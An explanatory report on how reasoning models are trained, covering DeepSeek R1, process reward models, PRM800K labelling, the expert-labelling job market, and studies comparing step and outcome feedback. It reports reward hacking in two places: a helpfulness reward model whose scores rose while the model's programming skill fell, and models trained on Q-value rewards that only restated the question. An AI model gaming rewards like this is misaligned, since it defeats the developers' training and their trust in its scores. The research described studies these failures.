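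The extra stages made little difference on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%. They helped much more with the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 83.5% on medium problems and from 17.1% to 34.4% on hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, lower than R1-Zero's 75.8%.

In an experiment on a smaller model, the reward for using one language kept responses consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly reduced programming scores. The reward model for helpfulness caused a more serious problem, known as reward hacking. In one run, the scores it gave kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. Rewards based on fixed rules or comparisons with a known answer were more robust.

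DeepSeek estimated that R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 cost $294,000 in total, assuming $2 per hour for each processor. The estimate excludes about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI models. DeepSeek denied that R1 had copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. This suggests that the method does not depend on copying a reasoning model, but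 the test did not measure how much V3-Base gained from the answers in its training data.

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek also used the roughly 800,000 examples from stage 3 to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

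| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model and needed fewer examples. The reinforcement learning run used 512 attempts per step, or more than 5 million in total. Each attempt provided little more information than whether its answer was correct, whereas a written solution provides a target for every token. However, the comparison leaves out the training of the teacher, R1, and the distilled model benefits from all the reinforcement learning that went into it.

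The smallest model's results show that the gains can be narrow. It beat GPT-4o easily on competition mathematics but did much worse on science questions and programming.

Reinforcement learning alone gave mixed results on small models. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, responses grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Qwen2-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B did improve. Both had already been trained extensively on mathematics, so a model's earlier training may matter as much as its size.

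### What is public about newer models

By August 2026, GRPO was widely used to train reasoning models, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues. They describe RLVR as a strong foundation for mathematics and code. For tasks without exact answers, researchers have turned to learned reward models, rubrics and language models as judges. Some also have models generate their own practice problems, so people need to write fewer.

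The published research described here does not establish how a laboratory trained any particular commercial model in 2026. That would require details of the base model, the training problems, the rewards and the amount of reinforcement learning. Even R1 is only partly documented. DeepSeek released the model's parameters and described its algorithm, the types of problem and the cost, but Scientific American reported that it did not publish the training data. Other researchers can therefore try the method on their own models and problems but cannot repeat the original training exactly.

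## How does an expert's judgement of a step become a training signal?

People mark the steps of some solutions as right or wrong, and developers train a process reward model (PRM) to predict those marks. The PRM can then score any number of steps that nobody has read. OpenAI's dataset PRM800K is a well-documented example, because Lightman and colleagues published both the labels and the labeling instructions.

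### How people labelled PRM800K

The labellers judged solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to MATH problems. They could see the right final answer but not the worked solution from the dataset. Knowing the answer sometimes helped them notice that they had misunderstood a problem. A worked solution might have biased them towards one method when another was equally good.

Each step received one of three labels.

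| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Positive | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and it moves the solution forward |
| Neutral | The step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, but makes no progress |
| Negative | Any other step |

A true step can still get a negative label. The instructions told labellers to reject a step if they would need paper and pencil to check it, because the model had not explained it well enough. Labellers also had to reject incomplete answers. Suppose a model rewrites *x*² + *x* = 0 as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, then writes that if *x* is not 0, it can divide by *x* to get *x* + 1 = 0. Both steps are true. But if it then answers *x* = −1, that last step gets a negative label, because the answer leaves out the solution *x* = 0.

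In one published record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first two steps describe its plan, and the labeller marked them neutral. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000, so the labeller marked the step negative. The remaining steps have no labels, even though several are correct. The labeller spent about four and a half minutes on the record.

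The rule of stopping at the first negative step came from experience in the first phase of the project. In that phase, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very little progress. This phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the labeller stopped at the first mistake.

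Steps after a mistake are also hard to judge. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that calculates *x* = 2 when it should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong value, so people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. Many annotation projects therefore ask only for the first error. The annotation program Potato does this by default, but it can instead collect independent ratings of every step (*Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*).

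Ending the labels at the first error works less well for reasoning models, which often make a mistake and then correct it. A PRM trained on such labels cannot learn to recognise the correction. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) addresses this with PRMs designed for solutions in which the model reconsiders its work.

### Who the labellers were

Before the second phase, every labeller had to mark solutions to 30 problems that the researchers had already marked. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more check problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. They removed labellers whose labelling quality fell too far and used common mistakes to prepare training material for the rest.

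The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers removed the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that labellers could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

Lightman and colleagues call these people data-labellers. They describe a test that the labellers had to pass but mention no degree or profession, so the labellers were "experts" only in that they could follow high-school competition mathematics well enough to find mistakes in it. They could disagree with the researchers a quarter of the time and still pass. Later projects on harder problems have used people with much more training. Zheng and colleagues, for example, recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and required them to pass an exam.

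### From labels to a score

Training a PRM uses the same kind of loss as imitating written solutions, but the targets are human labels. Lightman and colleagues gave a language model a problem and a solution up to the end of one step, and trained it to predict that step's label as a single token.

The trained PRM processes the solution only once and gives a probability for each of the three labels after every step. Suppose it gives a step a 70% chance of being positive, 25% of being neutral and 5% of being negative. The step's score is 0.95 if neutral counts as acceptable and 0.70 if it does not.

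To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Suppose solution A has four steps with scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, while solution B has ten steps that each score 0.98. Multiplying puts A slightly ahead, at about 0.821 to 0.817, but taking the lowest score puts B ahead, at 0.98 to 0.90.

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
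|---|---|---|
| A (4 steps) | 0.821 | 0.90 |
| B (10 steps) | 0.817 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks A above B, while taking the lowest score ranks B above A. The product estimates the chance that every step is right. It falls with each added step, which creates a slight bias against long solutions. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so ten steps with the same small risk of error lower the score no more than one such step does.

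The scores can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM was trained on a step only if all the earlier ones had passed. Its score for a step therefore estimates the chance that the step is right *given that* the previous steps are right, and the product of such probabilities is the chance that the whole solution is right. Scores for steps after a mistake have no such clear meaning, because the training data had no labels for those steps.

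The choice of rule made little difference. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% on MATH by using the product rule to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, counting neutral steps as acceptable. The other three combinations of rules scored between 77.4% and 77.8%, a difference of at most four problems out of 500.

Their examples show what such a PRM could and could not do. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model that wrote the solutions got it right in about 0.1% of attempts (roughly two in 1,860), and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. The PRM missed a mistake in a solution to another problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the chance that both bags end up as they started. The model counted five favourable outcomes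 out of 30 and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Labels on an obviously wrong solution do little to improve the PRM. Lightman and colleagues therefore selected what they call *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly. Choosing examples by how much they are expected to improve the model is called *active learning*.

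In each round of the second phase, the researchers generated new solutions, used the PRM to rank them, and sent the highest-ranked wrong ones to labellers. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase were correct to the end, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because convincing solutions usually contain several correct steps before the first mistake.

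To estimate how much this selection helped, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which their large PRM took the place of the human labellers:

1. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem.
2. They selected some of these solutions for labelling. Four-fifths were the most convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained, whether right or wrong.
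3. The large PRM labelled the selected solutions, and the researchers trained new small PRMs on the labels.
4. They compared the results with those of PRMs trained on randomly selected solutions.

The trends in the two sets of results suggest that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. If the same ratio held for labels from people, 800,000 selected labels would be worth about 2 million labels on random solutions.

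There are several reasons for caution about that figure. The researchers could not afford to test it with people. It counts labels rather than hours, and a convincing mistake may take a person longer to find than an obvious one. The model trained on the largest set of selected solutions also did slightly worse than the trend predicted, possibly because choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000 left less room to be selective. When the researchers retrained the selecting PRM between rounds, as they had done in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better.

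Because the selection rule relies on the final answer to identify wrong solutions, it also tends to miss those that reach the right answer through a faulty step. These are common on hard problems. In Zheng and colleagues' data, from openly available models of 2024, experts found a mistake in 51.8% of the right-answer solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

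### What developers do with a PRM

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses for models that judge steps, in search and in reinforcement learning.

In a search, the model proposes several possible next steps, the PRM scores them, and the software continues only from the best. This can save a lot of computation. With four options at each of ten steps, there are about a million possible solutions, but the model writes only 40 steps if the search keeps just the best option each time. However, the search may discard a good line of reasoning early.

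A correct step may also not be useful. If neutral labels count as acceptable, a PRM can give a high score to a step that only restates the problem. Search guided by those scores could then stall, as solutions built one acceptable step at a time often did in the first phase of PRM800K. A PRM for search therefore needs some measure of progress, such as the distinction between positive and neutral labels.

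In reinforcement learning, a PRM can supply the rewards, as in the version of GRPO that scores individual steps. The PRM's mistakes can do more damage here than when it chooses among finished solutions, where overrating one solution to a test problem results in one bad choice. If the PRM consistently overrates a certain kind of step during training, the model learns to write more steps of that kind.

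### How far experts agree

A process reward model (PRM) learns to imitate its labellers' judgements, so disagreement among labellers limits how accurate it can be. Experts usually agree on whether a solution contains a mistake, but they agree much less on where the first one is.

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications independently judged 180 solutions to university-level problems. They agreed on whether to accept or reject a solution 89.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.771, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when both rejected a solution, they identified the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and their choices were at most one step apart 76.9% of the time.

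Some of this disagreement may be about which step to blame rather than about the mathematics. If one step contains a poorly supported claim and the next step relies on it, either could count as the first mistake. The effect on a PRM is limited, because two annotators who mark different steps still give the same labels to every step before the earlier mark. But experts agree least about the location of the mistake, which is the information that process supervision adds to outcome supervision.

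ProcessBench shows that experts agree less often on harder problems. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same result. The table shows how often the first three agreed.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with a mistake | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
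| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures overstate agreement. They leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, the annotators also had reference solutions, which the researchers provided because annotators had hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves.

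Other studies report fairly high agreement on related tasks. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people who marked errors in the steps of puzzle solutions agreed with each other 89% to 93% of the time. These percentages can be misleading when most steps are correct, because two people who each reject a random tenth of the steps will agree on about 82% of them. *MathEDU* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and reports 0.78 for three specialists in mathematics education. This measures their agreement on the type of error in students' work, not its position.

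Adding reviewers can improve a project's labels, but it raises the cost. For *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in synthetic mathematics problems, 30 graduate students made the labels and two reviewers checked each label. The researchers excluded the work of anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%. The project took two months and cost about $50,000.

Pandit and colleagues needed even more time per label. They collected 200 solutions by leading 2025 models to problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, judged 1,860 steps, and the labels went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take around 215,000 hours. PRM800K must have needed far less, since its problems were easier and its checks lighter, but repeating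 it on olympiad problems would be expensive.

### Marking steps as a job

By 2025, people could do this work as a side job. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy, who worked for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. The friend wrote a problem with a single final answer, and a model tried to produce a correct solution leading to it. If the solution was wrong, he marked the first incorrect line and replaced it with a correct one, and the model continued from there. According to circe, a sound solution typically took up to three or four corrections.

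This kind of record contains more information than a PRM800K label. The failed line and its replacement follow the same earlier steps, so developers can use them as a negative and a positive example for a PRM, or train a model to imitate the corrected solution. But the model has the final answer from the start, as it does when STaR gives it a hint, so its mistakes may differ from those it would make on an unsolved problem.

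Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem and its answer. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but circe writes that half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If both kinds of task took equal time, the average was $37.50. The real rate could be lower, because the friend earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. The company eventually closed his account without giving a specific reason. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, so it does not show how common these conditions are.

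Advertised pay varies widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. In September 2026, the Swedish outlet Dagens PS reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claimed to pay an average of $111 an hour. Mercor's summary of job-site data put the average for all AI trainers at $31. Dagens PS also cites complaints about unpaid work. In a report it cites from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, workers described earning as little as €3 an hour, although the company had promised at least €26.

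The market for expert services in AI training is large, but none of the figures below isolates the marking of steps. Much of the work is writing problems or grading whole responses against rubrics. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm PitchBook that these services were worth at least $17 billion in early 2026. Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross annualised revenue of $3 billion.

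Company figures also give a rough idea of how much work this involves. Mercor claims on its website, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, that it pays experts more than $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that pays for about 36,000 hours of work, or 4,500 people working eight hours each. Foody has said that the company's network includes more than 100,000 experts, so most of them are probably working part-time or not at all on a given day. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that its contractors have no set hours. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

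As models improve, fewer people can find their mistakes. One supplier told Fast Company Middle East that it sometimes looked for particular individuals because so few people in the world were good enough. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, described problems that he expected no model to solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, the latest version of ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. He could still help models with other problems. In an interview published by Surge AI, which has an interest in showing the value of such work, he described a question that several leading models got wrong after trying to find the answer by brute force with a program. When he gave GPT-5 the steps of a better method, it followed them and reached the right answer.

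High pay does not guarantee an independent human judgement. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to write their critiques of a model's work. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing this, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A developer who buys a label produced this way pays an expert's rate for a model's output, which may repeat the mistakes the expert was supposed to catch.

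## Does feedback on steps work better than feedback on answers?

It depends on the difficulty of the problems and on how developers use the feedback. On grade-school problems, models trained with feedback on steps got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on answers, but wrote fewer wrong steps. On competition problems, a reward model trained on step labels was clearly better at picking out right answers than one trained on answer labels. The evidence for step feedback in reinforcement learning is more mixed, and DeepSeek trained R1 without step feedback.

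### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 70-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K. They trained the first to imitate the dataset's written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the training covers every step. They prompted the second with five worked examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose an answer by majority voting or with the help of a reward model.

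| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

With majority voting, training on final answers and training by imitating written solutions produced almost the same number of right answers. Answer feedback required much less text, since a final answer takes one to four tokens and a written solution takes hundreds. But among solutions with right answers, about one in five from the model trained only on answers contained a wrong step, compared with about one in nine from the model trained by imitation.

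In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. The answer is right, so training on answers would reward this solution in full. The researchers picked this example because its reasoning was especially bad.

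Trace error also affects how far users can trust a model that is allowed to decline to answer. When the researchers let the imitation-trained model skip the 30% of problems where the PRM's confidence was lowest, wrong answers fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. They fell only about threefold for the model trained on answers. This may be because a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps behind it are usually sound.

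The trace error figures are uncertain. Two people judged the steps, and the table gives the average of their ratings. If a solution counts as faulty only when both found a mistake, the rates with majority voting are 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for answer training. If one person's objection is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. Imitation has the lower rate either way, but how much lower is unclear. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34, because most solutions were sound. In one case, a rater rejected a solution for a blank line that the researchers would have accepted.

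### How an outcome reward model learned to check steps

Choosing solutions with an ORM cut the imitation-trained model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, even though the ORM had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the ORM's predictions with human labels. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched the answer labels, which the ORM was trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

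Part of this difference comes from how the labels work. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and then a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. The answer label marks every step as incorrect, while the step labels mark the first three as correct. When an ORM scores only those three steps, its input doesn't include the later mistake, so its scores will tend to match the step labels.

But the ORM's predictions also agreed more with the step labels than with the answer labels after the last step, when it had the whole solution. At that point, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to recognise sound steps more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other fields. In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so answer labels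 contain a lot of indirect information about the steps.

An outcome reward model (ORM) can provide some of the benefits of step feedback without any step labels. Replacing the answer check with ORM scores during reinforcement learning reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

The PRM did only slightly better than the ORM, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well step labels work on their own. The researchers started the PRM's training from the ORM's parameters and used just 1,560 labelled solutions, so they were comparing an ORM with the same ORM after a small amount of extra training on steps.

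### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on MATH. They did not train the generator (the model that wrote the solutions) with reinforcement learning, so their results show which feedback trains a better reward model, but the same feedback may not train a better generator.

The PRM solved 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did worse, and was only slightly better than majority voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the PRM's gain over the ORM at about 8%. If that is a relative gain, the ORM solved about 72%. The PRM's lead grew as the reward models had more solutions to choose from, and it appeared at every level of difficulty.

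This comparison was unequal in several ways. The PRM learned from solutions chosen to be convincing but wrong, while the ORM learned from 100 random solutions to each problem, a dataset more than ten times as large. The ORM's labels also came from an automatic check of the final answer, which marked some faulty solutions as correct. Adding the PRM's solutions to the ORM's training data did not improve the ORM.

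To make a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. As in the active learning experiment, the large PRM took the place of human labellers. There were three kinds of label:

- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first mistake.
- **Solution labels from the large PRM**, which accepted a solution only if every step passed.
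- **Solution labels from the answer key**, which accepted any solution with the right final answer.

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, followed by solution labels from the large PRM and then by the answer key. The answer key did worse than the PRM's solution labels because it accepts right answers reached through wrong steps. The large PRM also produced the step labels, so their advantage over its solution labels shows the value of knowing where the mistake is.

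Learning where a solution goes wrong can be much more informative than learning that it is wrong. Suppose that 95% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that a particular solution is wrong then provides only 0.07 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, learning which step contains it provides another 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues also attribute the PRM's success to this more precise feedback.

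However, the experiment compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal costs. A program can check answers almost for free, so a developer with a fixed budget could collect far more outcome labels. The large-scale comparison partly addresses this concern, since the PRM did better with much less data. The labels in the small-scale experiment also came from a model trained on step labels, so they may have been more consistent than labels from people.

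The researchers then tested the large reward models on recent science and mathematics exams, which were too new to be in the generator's original training data. Each reward model chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
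| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The AP exams are American tests at the level of a first university course, and the AMC exams are mathematics competitions. The PRM did best on all of them. The ORM did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competition problems. The paper's text gives 224 as the number of questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234, which fits the PRM's overall score better.

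### Does the amount of feedback explain the different results?

Lightman and colleagues argue that the two studies are consistent. Their small-scale results suggest that a small amount of step feedback works about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and that step feedback works better once there is more of it. If so, Uesato and colleagues collected too little step feedback to see its advantage.

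With 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, the earlier ORM would have learned from about 680,000 solutions, over 400 times as many as the PRM. But the PRM started from the ORM, so it had already benefited from the outcome labels. The result therefore shows that 1,560 solutions with step labels added little to what the ORM had learned, not that they could replace the outcome labels.

The amount of PRM data also cannot explain why imitation and answer training gave similar results with majority voting, because neither method used a reward model. In that comparison, the step feedback came from the thousands of written solutions in GSM8K.

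The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. In the small-scale experiment on MATH, step labels were already better with one solution per problem, so their advantage did not require a large dataset. Answer labels become less reliable on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues found that right answers with faulty steps are rare on GSM8K but common on olympiad problems. An ORM trained on GSM8K can therefore learn a good deal about steps from answers, so separate step labels add less.

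The second study changed the model, the benchmark and the amount of feedback at the same time. Its small-scale experiments show that step feedback can help even without a large model. They do not separate the effect of problem difficulty from the effect of the amount of feedback. Doing so would require testing the same range of dataset sizes on both easy and hard problems.

### What theory says

Theory can help to show whether step labels contain information that is impossible to recover from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied solutions in which every step has its own reward, but outcome feedback gives only the total. Suppose there are two options for the first step and two for the second, with these totals:

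| | Second step C | Second step D |
|---|---|---|
| First step A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| First step B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Nobody has scored the steps, but the totals show that step A is better than step B by 0.3 and step C is better than step D by 0.4. Jia and colleagues estimate step rewards similarly, by finding the rewards whose sums best match the totals. Developers can then use these estimates in any training method that needs step feedback.

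The estimates have to remain accurate for a new model that chooses different steps. For solutions with *H* steps, Jia and colleagues proved that the error in the new model's predicted average reward is, up to a constant, at most

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of solutions in the data, |*R*| is the number of possible reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the new model's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step in a given situation and how often that happens in the data.

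The main advance is that *C* applies to single steps instead of whole solutions. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the new model always takes an option that appears in half of the data, and that earlier choices don't affect later situations. Then *C* is 2, while the same ratio for the whole solution is 2^20, or about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback often depended on the larger number. Because step feedback also needs data in proportion to *C*, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of *H*. They suggest that any gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms.

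Those remaining factors could still matter in practice. To keep the bound on the error constant, the amount of data has to grow with *H*³, which is 1,000 for ten steps. This is the most data the method should need, and it may need much less.

The result is also less encouraging for language models, because the situation at each step normally includes everything the model has written so far. Two solutions that begin differently never return to the same situation, so *C* becomes about as large as the ratio for whole solutions. This weakens the guarantee for both step feedback and outcome feedback. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem for models that treat each token as a step.

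Their main theorem assumes a fixed set of solutions, but reinforcement learning lets the model make new attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and designed an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes as long as the range of situations that different models can reach is limited in a suitable sense. The algorithm has to estimate the step rewards and plan its next attempts together, because if it estimates the rewards first, it can get stuck making attempts that never reveal its mistakes.

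They also constructed a problem with only two steps where step feedback is essential. The reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with *d*² with step feedback, but exponentially with outcome feedback. Doubling *d* therefore roughly quadruples the attempts needed with step feedback and roughly squares the number needed with outcome feedback. The problem is artificial, so it does not show how much step feedback would help with ordinary mathematics.

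### Correct steps and useful steps

The PRMs described so far learned to predict whether a step is correct. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that training should instead reward steps that make success more likely, since a model may need to try simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution.

Automatic methods often score a step by its *Q-value*, the chance that a model will reach the right answer after taking it. The step's *advantage* is how much it changes that chance. Suppose the chance of success starts at 50% and three steps raise it to 60%, 90% and 100%. The advantages are +0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to the total rise of 0.5, while the Q-values add up to 2.5.

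Suppose a model restates the question six times and never solves the problem. The chance of success stays at 50%, so the advantages add up to zero, but the Q-values add up to 3.0. A model rewarded with Q-values would therefore score higher by stalling than by solving the problem. When Setlur and colleagues used Q-values from a strong model as rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question.

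Jia and colleagues proved that training on the advantages of any policy (a rule for choosing the next step) has the same best solution as training on the original reward. But they also constructed a case where training on Q-values instead produces a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

Q-values can also mislead a search that can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose one solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%, while another has a 30% chance and its next step raises it to 50%. A search based on Q-values ranks the first higher. Setlur and colleagues combine Q-values with advantages, so that the search also credits steps that make progress.

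### Choosing whose progress to measure

A step's advantage depends on the model that tries to finish the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*. If the prover is the model in training, its advantages add nothing, because standard reinforcement learning on outcomes already estimates them. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so neither one's advantages separate good steps from bad ones.

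One way to make a stronger prover is to let a model try *K* times and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. Suppose a good step raises *q* from 10% to 20%:

| Attempts by the prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 points |
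| 4 | 34.4% | 59.0% | +24.6 points |
| 32 | 96.6% | 99.9% | +3.4 points |

A step's value is easiest to see when the prover has 4 attempts. In search experiments with a small Gemma model from Google, provers with 4 attempts also worked better than those with 2 or 32. A prover can be weaker than the model being trained if it distinguishes between that model's steps and does not often prefer the wrong ones.

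Setlur and colleagues trained reward models to predict these advantages and tested them on MATH. Search guided by these reward models was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding the advantages to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7%, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as with outcome rewards alone. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both.

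An outcome reward penalises every step of a failed attempt, but the added step reward can encourage a step that made progress before a later mistake. This probably explains much of the gain. A program produced the step labels by completing solutions many times and checking the answers, so the experiment is evidence for feedback on steps but not for using experts to provide it. Training the extra reward model also takes many additional attempts.

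### Step feedback in reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no earlier work had successfully used the step scores of a process reward model (PRM) in reinforcement learning. They reported that automatically trained PRMs had improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2022 with human labels, starting from a model that imitated written solutions.

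| Source of the training signal | Wrong answers, one solution | Wrong answers, best of 96 | Trace error, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM scores | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| PRM scores | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the "best of 96" columns, a reward model helped choose among 96 solutions, and the versions trained on ORM and PRM scores performed almost equally well. The ORM version made fewer errors when each model gave only one solution.

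The difference may come more from the search than from the labels. For training, the ORM chose the best of 96 whole solutions, while the PRM chose among 96 options at each step. In separate tests, choosing step by step gave slightly worse results than choosing among whole solutions, because all 96 options for a step often contained the same mistake, which a solution written from the beginning has more chances to avoid.

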